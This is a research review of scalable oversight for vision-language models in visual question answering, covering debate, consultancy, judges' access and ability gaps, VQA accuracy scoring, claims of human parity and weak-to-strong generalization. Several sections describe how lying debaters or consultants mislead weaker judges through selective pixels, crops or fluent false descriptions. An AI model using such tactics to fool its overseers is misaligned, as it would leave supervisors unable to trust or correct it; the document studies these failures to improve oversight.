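# Scalable oversight of vision-language models in visual question answering

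## Judging answers about images, and why it is harder than judging text

In visual question answering (VQA), a system answers questions about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task in an open-ended form, where people can write any question about the image and the system answers in natural language. Some of their questions need only counting, such as how many slices of pizza there are. Others need recognition, such as what kind of cheese is on the pizza, or common sense as well as sight, such as whether a person in a photograph is expecting company. A general caption is of little use for answering these questions because they are about particular details. Nearly nine in ten answers in their dataset are a single word.

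Most systems that answer questions about images are now vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They answer questions about charts, medical scans and engineering diagrams, often with a paragraph of reasoning. A person or another model, called the judge, then has to decide whether the answer is right, or which of two answers is better. The judge may see less or know less than the model that gave the answer.

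Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker supervisor accurately judge or train a stronger model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain that developers who keep training models with human feedback will need that feedback to stay accurate even after the models pass expert level. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight as a weaker system reliably supervising a stronger one, so the supervisor need not be a person. This definition covers the many experiments that use a weak model in place of a human judge.

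To test an oversight method, the experimenter needs to know the right answers while the judge does not. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built a research programme around a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts work with the model, and the experimenter checks whether they reach the experts' standard. In the first trial, people simply questioned a language model in conversation on two hard question-answering tasks, and this worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. Kenton and colleagues simplify the design by replacing the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with weaker models.

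### Debate and consultancy

Suppose an airport scanner produces an X-ray image of a crowded suitcase, and two vision-language models are asked how many loose batteries the suitcase holds. One answers four, and the other answers five.

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a judge questions it before deciding. The consultant might argue that there are five batteries. The judge asks where the fifth battery is and how it differs from the lipstick next to it, reads the reply, and picks a number. In debate, two models argue for different answers over a fixed number of rounds, and a judge decides between them. The model arguing for five batteries might point to a cylinder behind the belt buckle, and its opponent might reply that this cylinder is the lipstick.

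Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a zero-sum game in which each agent tries only to win the judge's verdict. The proposal relies on their claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge does not have to survey everything there is to know about either place, because the two sides follow a single line of objections to a statement that the judge can settle. Much of the trouble with images comes at this last step, since a dispute about a picture tends to end in a statement about what the picture shows.

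Consultancy serves mainly as a baseline. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran every consultancy twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues did the same, and concede that this makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who answers alone is a more informative baseline.

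### What the judge lacks

Suppose the judge of the suitcase dispute reads the question and the arguments but never sees the X-ray. This judge has an access gap, which is a disadvantage from lacking information that the model has. A judge who sees only the text is a blind judge, and one who also sees the image is a sighted judge. Showing the judge the image, where possible, closes the access gap at once.

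Having the same information may not make the judge good at counting batteries. An ability gap is a disadvantage from perceiving, knowing or reasoning less well with the same information, and a judge can be weak in just one of these. A judge with weaker perception sees two overlapping batteries behind a buckle as one shape. A judge who lacks expert knowledge sees every shape distinctly but cannot tell a lithium cell from a lipstick by how dark it appears. If the scanner supplies one view from above and one from the side, a judge with weaker reasoning may recognise every battery in both views but fail to match the shapes between them, and so count the same battery twice.

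Researchers have often used a difference in access to information to stand in for a difference in ability. Irving and colleagues explicitly proposed this in 2018, when most systems were weaker than people and an experiment could not easily put a person in charge of a more capable model. They suggested hiding a source of information from the judge instead. Khan and colleagues did this with text, asking judges to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. With debate, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues also caution that future models may outdo their supervisors in ways other than having read more.

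Such results may not carry over well to cases where the judge is less capable than the debaters, rather than less informed. Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on text tasks. When the judge could not see the source article, debate generally beat the judge answering alone, although the weakest judge gained nothing. When the judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in capability, debate brought a small advantage or none. On the hidden-article tasks, every judge they tested did better when given the article than when given arguments about it.

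Newer evidence suggests that debate can help across an ability gap, at least when the judge is a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had a strong model debate little-known scientific and technological topics before people with no expertise in them, with no source hidden from anyone. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Weaker model judges gave mixed results: GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. These experiments used only text, but they matter for image experiments because a weak model that stands in for a human judge may respond to a debate quite differently from the human.

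### Quotations, crops and descriptions

Debate over a hidden source needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. For example, Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the text experiments, quotations provide this evidence. Khan and colleagues let debaters put a passage in quotation tags. A program then searched the story for those exact words and marked the quotation as verified if it found a match. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

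Verifying quotations with a string search may account for most of the benefit of debate over text. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in the results of Khan and colleagues, judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. They add that verifying quotations this way may be unrealistic in the situation scalable oversight is meant to address, where a string search may not be able to check the stronger party's evidence. If verified quotation does provide much of the benefit, it matters a great deal whether images allow anything comparable.

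The nearest visual equivalent to a verified quotation is a crop. A debater cuts out the corner of the X-ray with the belt buckle, and a program confirms that the crop is genuine by comparing its pixels with the original file. But a judge who can follow a text debate can also read a quotation, whereas someone still has to look at the crop and recognise a battery or a lipstick. Confirming where the pixels come from doesn't settle a dispute about what they show. A blind judge gets nothing from the crop, and a sighted judge gets only as much as their perception and knowledge allow.

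The alternative is to describe the image in words. A debater might report that four cylindrical batteries lie beside a phone charger with clothing underneath. This could be accurate and still omit the cylinder behind the buckle. No description of a picture is complete, and the debater being judged chooses what to leave out. A debater can also quote a story selectively, but the opponent can then quote the missing passage and have a program verify it. With an image, the opponent can only offer another description, and a blind judge, who cannot see the image, has no independent way to check either one. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) gave a blind judge descriptions from both debaters instead of citations. They acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can lead the judge to a false conclusion.

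Evidence from text tasks suggests that this loss is serious. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers code and logic problems, on which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the judges verified far less once a critic was added. A judge can verify a disputed step in a logic problem by working through it, but a blind judge has no comparable way to verify a claim about the belt buckle.

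A judge that cannot see an image can still assess answers about it using trusted facts from a third party. In *EviSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for vision-language models, a GPT-5.4 judge scores the models' outputs using reference annotations of each scenario instead of the images. In a blinded audit of 200 records, the judge agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of decisions about the models' ordinary responses and 84.3% of the more detailed fields about evidence. This is a sensible way to run a benchmark, but as a method of scalable oversight it depends on a reliable account of the image from someone other than the model being judged, which is in short supply.

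### False premises and likely answers

A judge who cannot see the image may not be able to catch a wrong answer by looking for bad reasoning, because the reasoning can be valid even when a premise about the image is false. Suppose a debater argues that a suitcase holds five loose batteries because there are four cylinders by the charger and one behind the buckle, all five are batteries, and none is inside a device. The inference is valid, but if the fifth cylinder is a lipstick, the conclusion is false, and the judge cannot tell this from the wording. Cross-examination helps only if the debater contradicts itself, and a debater who sincerely misperceived the object, or who lies carefully, need not do so.

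In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) start from a correct chain of reasoning about an image and make two altered versions. The first has a logical error, made by changing a single inference step. The second has a visual error, made by changing a single claim about what the image shows while keeping the text fluent, so that only the image reveals the error. If the false value is exactly as plausible, as text, as the true one, a judge that cannot see the image prefers the correct version to the one with the visual error at a rate of (1 − t)/2, where t is the share of pairs it scores as ties. This rate cannot exceed one half, however well the judge reasons. They ran five openly available models on text alone across four datasets, and none of the twenty results differed reliably from one half. However, the highest rate was 0.64 and several samples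 were small, so the wording may sometimes have hinted at which version was correct.

In ordinary use, the false answer is often the more plausible one. A language prior makes an answer likely from the wording of the question alone. Batteries tend to come in packs of four, so "four" sounds right before anyone has looked at the suitcase. Agrawal and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2015. They told question writers to ask only questions that required the image. For the multiple-choice version, they collected wrong answers that sounded plausible by having other people answer without seeing the image.

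*MJ1* (2026) cites earlier research finding that vision-language models do dramatically worse on vision-centred tasks than their own visual encoders (the components that turn the picture into numbers for the language part), because the language part relies too heavily on its prior expectations. A model judge can therefore receive the picture and still decide as though it were absent, and researchers have since tried to measure how often this happens. An answer or verdict is called grounded if it depends on what the image shows. A correct answer is not necessarily grounded, since a model could guess "four" without using the image and be right.

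### The case that images are easier

There is also a good argument that answers about images are easier to judge than answers about text, because people see quickly and with little effort. If a debater draws a box on a photograph and claims that it contains a dog, a sighted person can check the claim at a glance. By contrast, the stories that Khan and colleagues used have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps twenty minutes of reading, and even a verified quotation from one may depend on pages of context. Debate also makes claims of absence easier to test. A judge working alone would have to search a whole suitcase to establish that it holds no fifth battery, whereas in a debate the opponent would have to point to one to refute the claim.

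Irving and colleagues relied on something like this when they considered questions too large for the judge to take in. Their example is a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, of which the agents would reveal only small regions. They also give a procedure for disputed counts, with prime numbers as the case, and it adapts readily to the suitcase. The first model states the total number of batteries and the number in each half of the image. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent names it. The first model then divides that half, the opponent names the wrong quarter, and so on. With an image cut into 1,024 squares, ten divisions bring the whole dispute down to one square. The judge has only to check some additions and look once. (Batteries that lie across a cut need a rule, for instance that each belongs to the square containing its centre.)

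Irving and colleagues argued that the judge needs to see almost none of the image. They built a website on which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters may draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, and each may reveal one pixel. If one debater falsely claims that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden effectively concedes the claim. They report that lying was extremely difficult in informal play. But informal play about cats and dogs is weak evidence, and the method requires an honest debater who sees the picture correctly and knows how to use the rules.

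The argument is right about questions that depend on a small region whose content the judge can recognise. Researchers tested marked regions as a method in 2025 and 2026. The halving procedure removes only the crowding. It ends at a single square with a single cylinder in it, and a judge who cannot tell a battery from a lipstick is no better off than at the start. Some visual questions cannot be narrowed to one square. Whether a photograph looks staged, or whether its shadows are consistent with one light source, depends on relations across the whole image, so a box around any one part may leave out what the judge needs.

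### What is peculiar to images

Several of these difficulties would arise with any source that the judge cannot see. A debater can be as selective about a contract or a story as about an X-ray, and a false premise about an unseen contract is as internally consistent as one about an unseen suitcase. Judges can also make plausible guesses about text. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges who had not read the story still chose the right answer 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. An experiment with a blind judge therefore largely tests oversight with a hidden source in general, which could in principle be a recording or a document instead of an image.

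Images create two further difficulties. First, a written debate can quote text evidence exactly, but someone has to perceive what an image shows before it can support or refute a sentence, and a string search cannot check that perception. Sound recordings share this problem. Second, showing the judge the image closes the access gap but leaves part of the ability gap open. Readers of a verified quotation may disagree about its meaning but rarely about which words are on the page, whereas two viewers of the same crop can disagree about what is there at all, and the weaker viewer may have no way of knowing that they are the weaker one.

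## Human answers as the standard, 2015–2022

The VQA dataset of 2015 uses answers from crowd workers, rather than experts, as its standard of correctness. Agrawal and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write questions about photographs, and then had ten other workers answer each question. In effect, those ten workers judge systems' answers in advance, so a program can score any number of systems without asking anyone again.

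Human answers were a suitable standard in 2015, when people were far better at the task than any system. Workers were told to write questions that a "smart robot" probably could not answer but that any human could answer easily while looking at the image. Other workers guessed how old someone would have to be to answer a sample of the questions, and they thought a child of eight or younger could answer 55% of them.

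### The accuracy formula

People disagree, and they also word the same answer differently, so Agrawal and colleagues gave partial credit. If n annotators gave the same answer as the system, then

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

and three matching annotators are enough for full marks. Before comparing answers, the program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips out punctuation and articles. After that the match must be exact. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, point out that exact matching penalises "dog" as heavily as "zebra" when the expected answer is "dogs".

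In a footnote, Agrawal and colleagues add a step to make system scores comparable with human scores. Each annotator can be compared with only nine others, so they score a system against each of the ten possible groups of nine annotators and average the results. Suppose two of the ten annotators answered "five" to a question about batteries, and the system also answers "five". Eight of the groups contain both of those annotators and give a score of 2/3. The other two groups contain only one of them and give 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. If three annotators answered "five", seven groups give 1 and three give 2/3, which averages 0.9. If four did, every group contains at least three of them, so the average is 1.

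| Annotators (of ten) who gave the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 |

Any answer given by more than three annotators scores 1, so if five say "yes" and five say "no", both answers get full marks. Kafle and Kanan found that on more than 13% of yes/no questions, "yes" and "no" were each given by more than three annotators. They also calculated that a system answering "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71%, although "yes" was the majority answer to only 58% of them.

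A correct answer that no annotator gave scores 0. A correct answer can also score lower than a bad one, as in an example from Kafle and Kanan. The question is "Why would you say this woman is strong?", and the woman is upside down on a stool. Five annotators answered "yes", which doesn't answer the question, and the other five each described what she was doing in different words. The formula gives "yes" a score of 1 and "headstand" a score of 0.3.

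### What human accuracy measures

By this measure, people scored 83.30% on the original dataset: 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on questions answered with a number and 72.67% on everything else. The overall figure measures how often people agree with one another, so it does not mean that they get about one question in six wrong. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which tracked progress on the benchmark, refers readers to the original paper's section on "Inter-Human Agreement" for details of human accuracy.

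Human accuracy was 96.43% on questions beginning "is there" but 21.50% on questions beginning "why". The "why" score is low because people give reasons in their own words and few use the same phrase, not because they misunderstand the questions. When Agrawal and colleagues let people choose from 18 listed answers, average accuracy on a sample of 3,000 questions was 88.53%, compared with 80.62% when people answered in their own words. Most of the gain came from questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical.

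The same study gives an early indication of how much accuracy a judge loses without seeing the image. People who saw only the question scored 40.81%. People who also read a caption written by someone who had seen the image scored 57.47%, still far below those who saw the image.

Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, found that all ten annotators gave the same answer to 54% of yes/no questions about photographs, 35% of number questions and 22% of the rest. At least three annotators agreed on all but 5% of questions. *DLWM* (2026) finds that fewer than seven annotators gave the most common answer on 18.6% of validation questions in VQA v2, the later version of the dataset, so most questions have a clear favourite answer.

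In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019), Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari studied about 45,000 questions whose ten answers were not all identical. The questions came from VQA v2 and VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken with their phones. Five workers looked at each question with its answers and picked every reason for the differences that applied from a list of nine. The most common reasons, counting only those that at least two workers picked for a question, were ambiguity (81.3% of questions), answers at different levels of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing" (72.9%), and synonyms (68.3%). Careless or spam answers accounted for about 1%. One ambiguous question asked where the baby elephants were, and the answers included "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". People who answer differently may also have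 different objects in mind, so *VQA Therapy* (2023) records whether the answers to a question refer to the same part of the image.

Poor images were a factor in 23.8% of the VizWiz questions but only 2.6% of those from VQA v2. Difficulty was a factor in about 3% of the VizWiz questions and 12% of those from VQA v2. Bhattacharya and colleagues count a question as difficult if it needs expertise, such as telling whether a rash comes from a bug bite, or more effort than people will give it, such as counting a field of sheep. These are the important cases for scalable oversight because some annotators lack the ability to answer them correctly. The 12% figure is probably too low, because Bhattacharya and colleagues left out every question on which the ten annotators agreed, including any that all ten got wrong in the same way.

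### Balanced pairs in VQA v2

A system could often predict the annotators' answers from the question alone. Agrawal and colleagues' best system scored 57.75% on the development test, and a version of it that never received the image scored 50.39%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that, in the original dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A system that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on them. This was partly because the question writers could see the photograph, so they tended to ask whether there was a clock tower only when there was one.

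To catch systems that answer without using the image, Goyal and colleagues gave each question a second image with a different answer. They showed a worker the question, its original answer and the 24 images most similar to the first, and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image. If the answer is "tennis" for one image and "baseball" for the other, a system that ignores the images will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

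The balance is imperfect. For 22% of questions, workers could find no suitable image, often because it would have to show something rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. For about 9% of questions, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the old one.

Still, the pairs showed how much systems had relied on language priors. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge fell from 60.36% on the original validation questions to 54.22% on the balanced ones, and from 81.20% to 70.40% on yes/no questions. Training on the full balanced dataset raised its overall score to 59.14%. Another system answered both halves of a pair correctly only 13.5% of the time, and 17.7% after training on balanced data. A system with no access to the images scored 44.26% on the new test set. As late as 2026, researchers were still finding benchmarks that models could partly answer without images.

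Balancing makes grounding more important, because a system now has to use the image to score well. But balancing doesn't check the annotators' answers. VQA v2 kept the ten answers per question and the scoring formula, so even a system that uses both images carefully is still scored on its agreement with people.

### The 2021 claim of human parity

By 2021 the best systems were within a point or two of the human score on VQA v2. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering*, then announced that AliceMind-MMU, a system built at Alibaba, had passed it. At its core are 46 vision-language models that vote on an answer, choosing from a fixed list of 3,129. Separate modules read printed text and clock faces, and a small network decides which part of the system should handle each question. These are its scores on the standard test set:

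| Question type | AliceMind-MMU (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.26 | 80.83 |
| Yes/no | 93.55 | 95.48 |
| Number | 72.01 | 81.29 |
| Other | 72.67 | 67.97 |

The model scored 0.43 points higher than people overall, entirely because of its lead on the "other" questions, which make up about half of the dataset. People scored higher on yes/no questions and more than nine points higher on number questions.

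Yan and colleagues also sorted 1,000 validation questions by the abilities they required. The system scored higher than people on common sense, which covers everyday matters such as colours and weather (83.60% to 80.04%), and on specialised recognition, such as identifying dog breeds (68.14% to 59.76%). People scored higher on counting (81.29% to 77.76%) and much higher on reading text in the image (76.62% to 52.03%). Some of these groups are small, and the system's apparent advantage at reading clocks, for example, is based on seven questions.

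The comparison measured how often each side's answers matched those of a group of annotators. Yan and colleagues make a narrower claim in their discussion than in their title. They limit the achievement to a closed set of answers and name two weaknesses, counting and combining text with visual detail.

### Agreeing as well as a person and seeing as well as one

This result could be used to argue that the system sees about as well as people do, since people answer by looking and the system's answers match other people's as often as theirs do, about 81% of the time. Averaging over groups of nine makes part of this comparison fair. If the human figure came from scoring each annotator against the other nine, as the 2015 footnote implies, an eleventh worker recruited in the same way should on average score the same as the first ten.

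A system can match people's answers more often than people match each other's, even if it sees the image no better than they do. Suppose six annotators answer "grass" and the other four give four different answers, each reasonable. When each annotator is scored against the other nine, the six get 100% and the four get 0%, so human accuracy on this question is 60%. A system that has learned that people usually answer "grass" to such questions gets 100% simply by avoiding the less common answers.

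The original dataset offers good evidence that systems learned such habits. Without the image, people scored 40.81% and Agrawal and colleagues' system scored 50.39%, although the two figures come from different portions of the test data. Sight cannot explain the system's advantage of nearly ten points, but the system had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions with their answers, and the people had not. AliceMind-MMU was trained similarly. Its training targets gave credit for annotators' answers, and its list of permitted answers limited it to common wordings, while the annotators were simply asked for a brief phrase. AliceMind-MMU did best against people on the "other" questions, where there are many ways to word an answer, and worst on numbers, where there are few, which may reflect this training.

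Familiarity with the annotators' habits is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues attribute the system's lead on specialised recognition to knowledge that ordinary annotators lack. This is plausible, since a system trained on millions of images may well recognise more breeds of dog than a typical worker. In one of their examples, the system correctly reads a clock as 8:05, while some annotators confuse the hands and answer 1:40. The overall score does not distinguish these successes from gains due to well-chosen wording. It also hides failures at reading and counting, which suggest that the system did not see as well as a person.

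Giving the most common answer to a question is also different from reproducing the spread of answers people give. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which even the best vision-language models struggled to reproduce that spread.

### Models that are better than their annotators

In the clock example, the system gets credit only because enough annotators read the clock correctly. If all ten had answered 1:40, the correct answer of 8:05 would have scored 0. The formula can therefore reward a system for being more accurate than the average annotator, but not for being right when every annotator is wrong.

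Under the formula, an answer's score never falls as more annotators give it, so the most common answer always earns the highest score available on that question. A system that always predicted the most common answer would therefore get the maximum score, and even a system that perceived every image perfectly could not beat it. Suppose all ten annotators make the same mistake on 5% of the questions. A model that is right about every image loses five points, while a model that shares the annotators' mistakes on those questions loses nothing. A third model that repeats the annotators' correct answers elsewhere but makes different mistakes on that 5% gets the same score as the first.

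Wrong labels are more common among the images that good models fail on, at least in image classification. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a dataset that gives each photograph one label, and compared the labels with a later human relabelling. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the original label.

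Guo had no such relabelling for VQA v2, so counted an official answer as disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators gave it. Disputed answers were likewise concentrated among the questions that vision-language models failed, and their share followed the curve fitted to ImageNet with an average error of 1.6 points. This is weaker evidence, because a disputed answer may still be right. The pattern also did not hold in AdVQA, another set of questions chosen to be hard for models, where Guo expected more disputed answers than in VQA v2 but found fewer.

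This mattered little while the questions were about pizza slices and the colour of a cat, because ten people are rarely all wrong about such things and the common answer is usually the true one. But suppose ten ordinary workers look at the X-ray of the suitcase and all count four batteries because the fifth is behind the belt buckle. A model that finds the fifth battery scores 0, and training on the workers' answers would teach it to say four. The score alone cannot distinguish this model from one that miscounted, so someone would have to open the suitcase to tell them apart.

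## Weak supervisors tested on images, 2018–2024

Human workers are weak supervisors when they all overlook a battery in an image that the model finds. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tested weak supervision on images in three ways, using models in place of human supervisors. A team at OpenAI had two agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. Another OpenAI team trained a strong vision model on a weak model's labels. A team at Google DeepMind had models debate college-level questions about images in front of a judge. The classifier lacked most of the pixels and the weak model lacked skill, but the judge had both the images and the skill, which limits what the debate experiment can tell us about weak supervisors.

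### A debate in pixels

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues designed one that needs almost no language. It uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters can only name digits and cite pixels as evidence.

The judge, a small neural network for classifying images, was trained before any debate took place. A program picked six non-zero pixels at random from each training image (part of the pen stroke, not the black background), and the network learned to classify the digit from those six alone. A second judge was trained on four pixels. With random pixels, the six-pixel judge was correct 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

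The game then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see the whole digit, and the judge sees nothing.
2. The honest debater claims the true digit, say a 4, and the liar claims a different one, say a 9.
3. They take turns revealing one non-zero pixel each, until the judge has four or six.
4. The judge scores all ten digits on the evidence of those pixels. The debater whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight digits don't count.

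A search program, not a trained network, chose each debater's moves by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would score the result. Both sides could therefore test their moves on the actual judge, which no debater could do with a person. For each image, the program played the game against all nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any of them succeeded. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed throughout. Training it during the game would have required the right answers, which a real supervisor would not have.

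| Evidence given to the judge | Four pixels (%) | Six pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 48.2 | 59.4 |
| Debate, liar may change the lie | 59.7 | 74.4 |
| Debate, liar names the lie in advance | 85.2 | 88.9 |

The middle row comes from a harder version of the game, in which the liar wins if the judge's top choice among all ten digits is wrong. The rows are more comparable than this difference suggests, because random pixels would score the same under either rule. On any one set of pixels, the true digit beats all nine rivals exactly when it is the judge's top choice. Debate does better than random pixels partly because the honest debater chooses informative pixels, and partly because the liar must name the lie in advance, which lets the honest debater choose different pixels against each lie. To defend a 4 against a 9, for example, the honest debater needs only pixels that fit a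 4 better than a 9. With six pixels, the two effects are about equal, at 15.0 and 14.5 points. With four pixels, the second effect accounts for more than two thirds of the gain.

Debaters cannot falsify a pixel, because they choose only which one to reveal and the game copies its brightness from the image. But a liar can still mislead the judge through the choice of pixels. For example, the strokes of a 4 and a 9 overlap, so a liar can reveal only pixels that both digits share. Liars succeeded mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and they could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because their rules allowed debaters to reveal only non-zero pixels. Under those rules, an honest debater could not refute an 8 by revealing a black pixel where part of the 8 should be. Honest debaters may therefore lose even with true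 evidence if they cannot show that something is absent.

Irving and colleagues proposed a version of debate for people, in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. In their example, the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the debate continues until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments with people for later. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a 2019 paper on the theory of debate, mentions one follow-up with images, in which Kovařík used debate to train an image classifier.

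The digit game is a clean test of an access gap, since everything the judge receives is true. In most disputes about pictures, the judge can also receive false claims, because the disagreement is over what the pixels show. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the pixel results promising, but asked whether truth would keep its advantage beyond "easily fact-checkable statements". It also asked whether people could judge accurately when the debaters surpassed them at persuasion and deception.

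### Whether the second debater is needed

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, a weak baseline that a single adviser who chose pixels helpfully would also beat. A later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, repeats the experiment and adds a consultant. The judge sees four of the 36 square cells in each image. On MNIST, the judge named the right digit from random cells 60.59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99.24% when a program chose the four cells that made the judge most confident in a strong classifier's answer. Four helpfully chosen cells can therefore hold nearly all the information the judge needs.

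The consultant in this game names a digit and tries to reveal the four cells that make the judge most confident in it. The experiment varies how hard the consultant searches, from picking cells at random to finding the best four. Searching harder made consultancy 3.1% to 22.8% less accurate across all six image collections tested, because the consultant found cells that misled the judge. Debate's accuracy stayed about the same. With the most thorough search, debate was 4.8% to 22.9% more accurate than consultancy.

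But debate never did more than 2.9% better than a consultant with no skill at choosing cells. Such a consultant in effect pools the judge's opinions over many random sets of cells, without any argument. The post concludes that the opponent mainly helps by stopping the first agent from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also disappeared when the judges trained on the pixels that the agents chose. On MNIST, the judge trained with a consultant named the right digit 95.79% of the time, compared with 92.30% for the best judge trained on debates, when neither was told which digits the agents had claimed. This training uses the true labels, which Irving and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the game, so the results show only how well a judge could learn to do with those labels. Still, they suggest that the original judge was easy to fool partly because it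 treated the pixels as a random sample, although the agents had picked them.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when a strong model is trained on a weak supervisor's verdicts as they are. The strong model, or student, might learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. But if it already represents the task well internally, as it may, the labels only need to indicate which task to do, and a few wrong ones may not matter much. Burns and colleagues use the term weak-to-strong generalization for cases where the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor.

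They measure it with three accuracies. Let W be the accuracy of the weak supervisor, S the accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and C the accuracy of the same student trained on the true labels, which serves as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have if the supervisor had made no mistakes. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

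Most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues used language models, but an appendix describes one with photographs from ImageNet. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on two versions of DINO, a vision model that learns from pictures without labels. Burns and colleagues left DINO unchanged and trained only a final layer, which turns DINO's representation of an image into a category. They trained this layer on 40,000 images labelled by AlexNet and tested it on 10,000 others. AlexNet and the students received the same photographs, so they differed in ability but not in access to the images.

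The larger student, ViT-B/8, recovered (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%, of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling. The smaller one, ResNet-50, recovered 57.8%. The larger student gained more points over AlexNet (7.6 against 4.1) but finished further below its ceiling (10.7 points against 3.0). If this pattern held for still stronger students, weak labels would leave more of their ability unused, but two students are too few to establish a trend.

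The experiment also counters one objection to the language results. Language models learn from text in which people do many of the test tasks well, so the models' abilities may be unusually easy to bring out. A model that surpassed people would have no examples at its own level to learn from. DINO had never trained on labels for ImageNet or any other classification task, yet the students built on it still beat their supervisor.

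Two later papers repeated the test with AlexNet as supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a much higher PGR for the same kind of student:

| Student | AlexNet (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/8, Burns and colleagues | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |
| ViT-B/8, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 61.0 |

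Encouraging the student to make confident predictions raised the PGR to 68.1%. Using seven weak supervisors instead of one raised it to only 69.5% at best. One way of combining three supervisors left the student with 50.0% accuracy, lower than a single AlexNet's.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also found higher accuracy for ViT-B/8 than Burns and colleagues had. The set-ups differed only in how the final layer worked and was trained. The 41.5% figure therefore reflects one training method as much as it reflects how well AlexNet can teach DINO. The same paper found that students were more accurate the more they disagreed with AlexNet's labels, as one would expect if they were avoiding its mistakes.

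All of these student models sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, which is very different from answering questions about a photograph. Burns and colleagues also tested their student against the labels on ImageNet's validation images. Guo's comparison showed that some of those labels are wrong.

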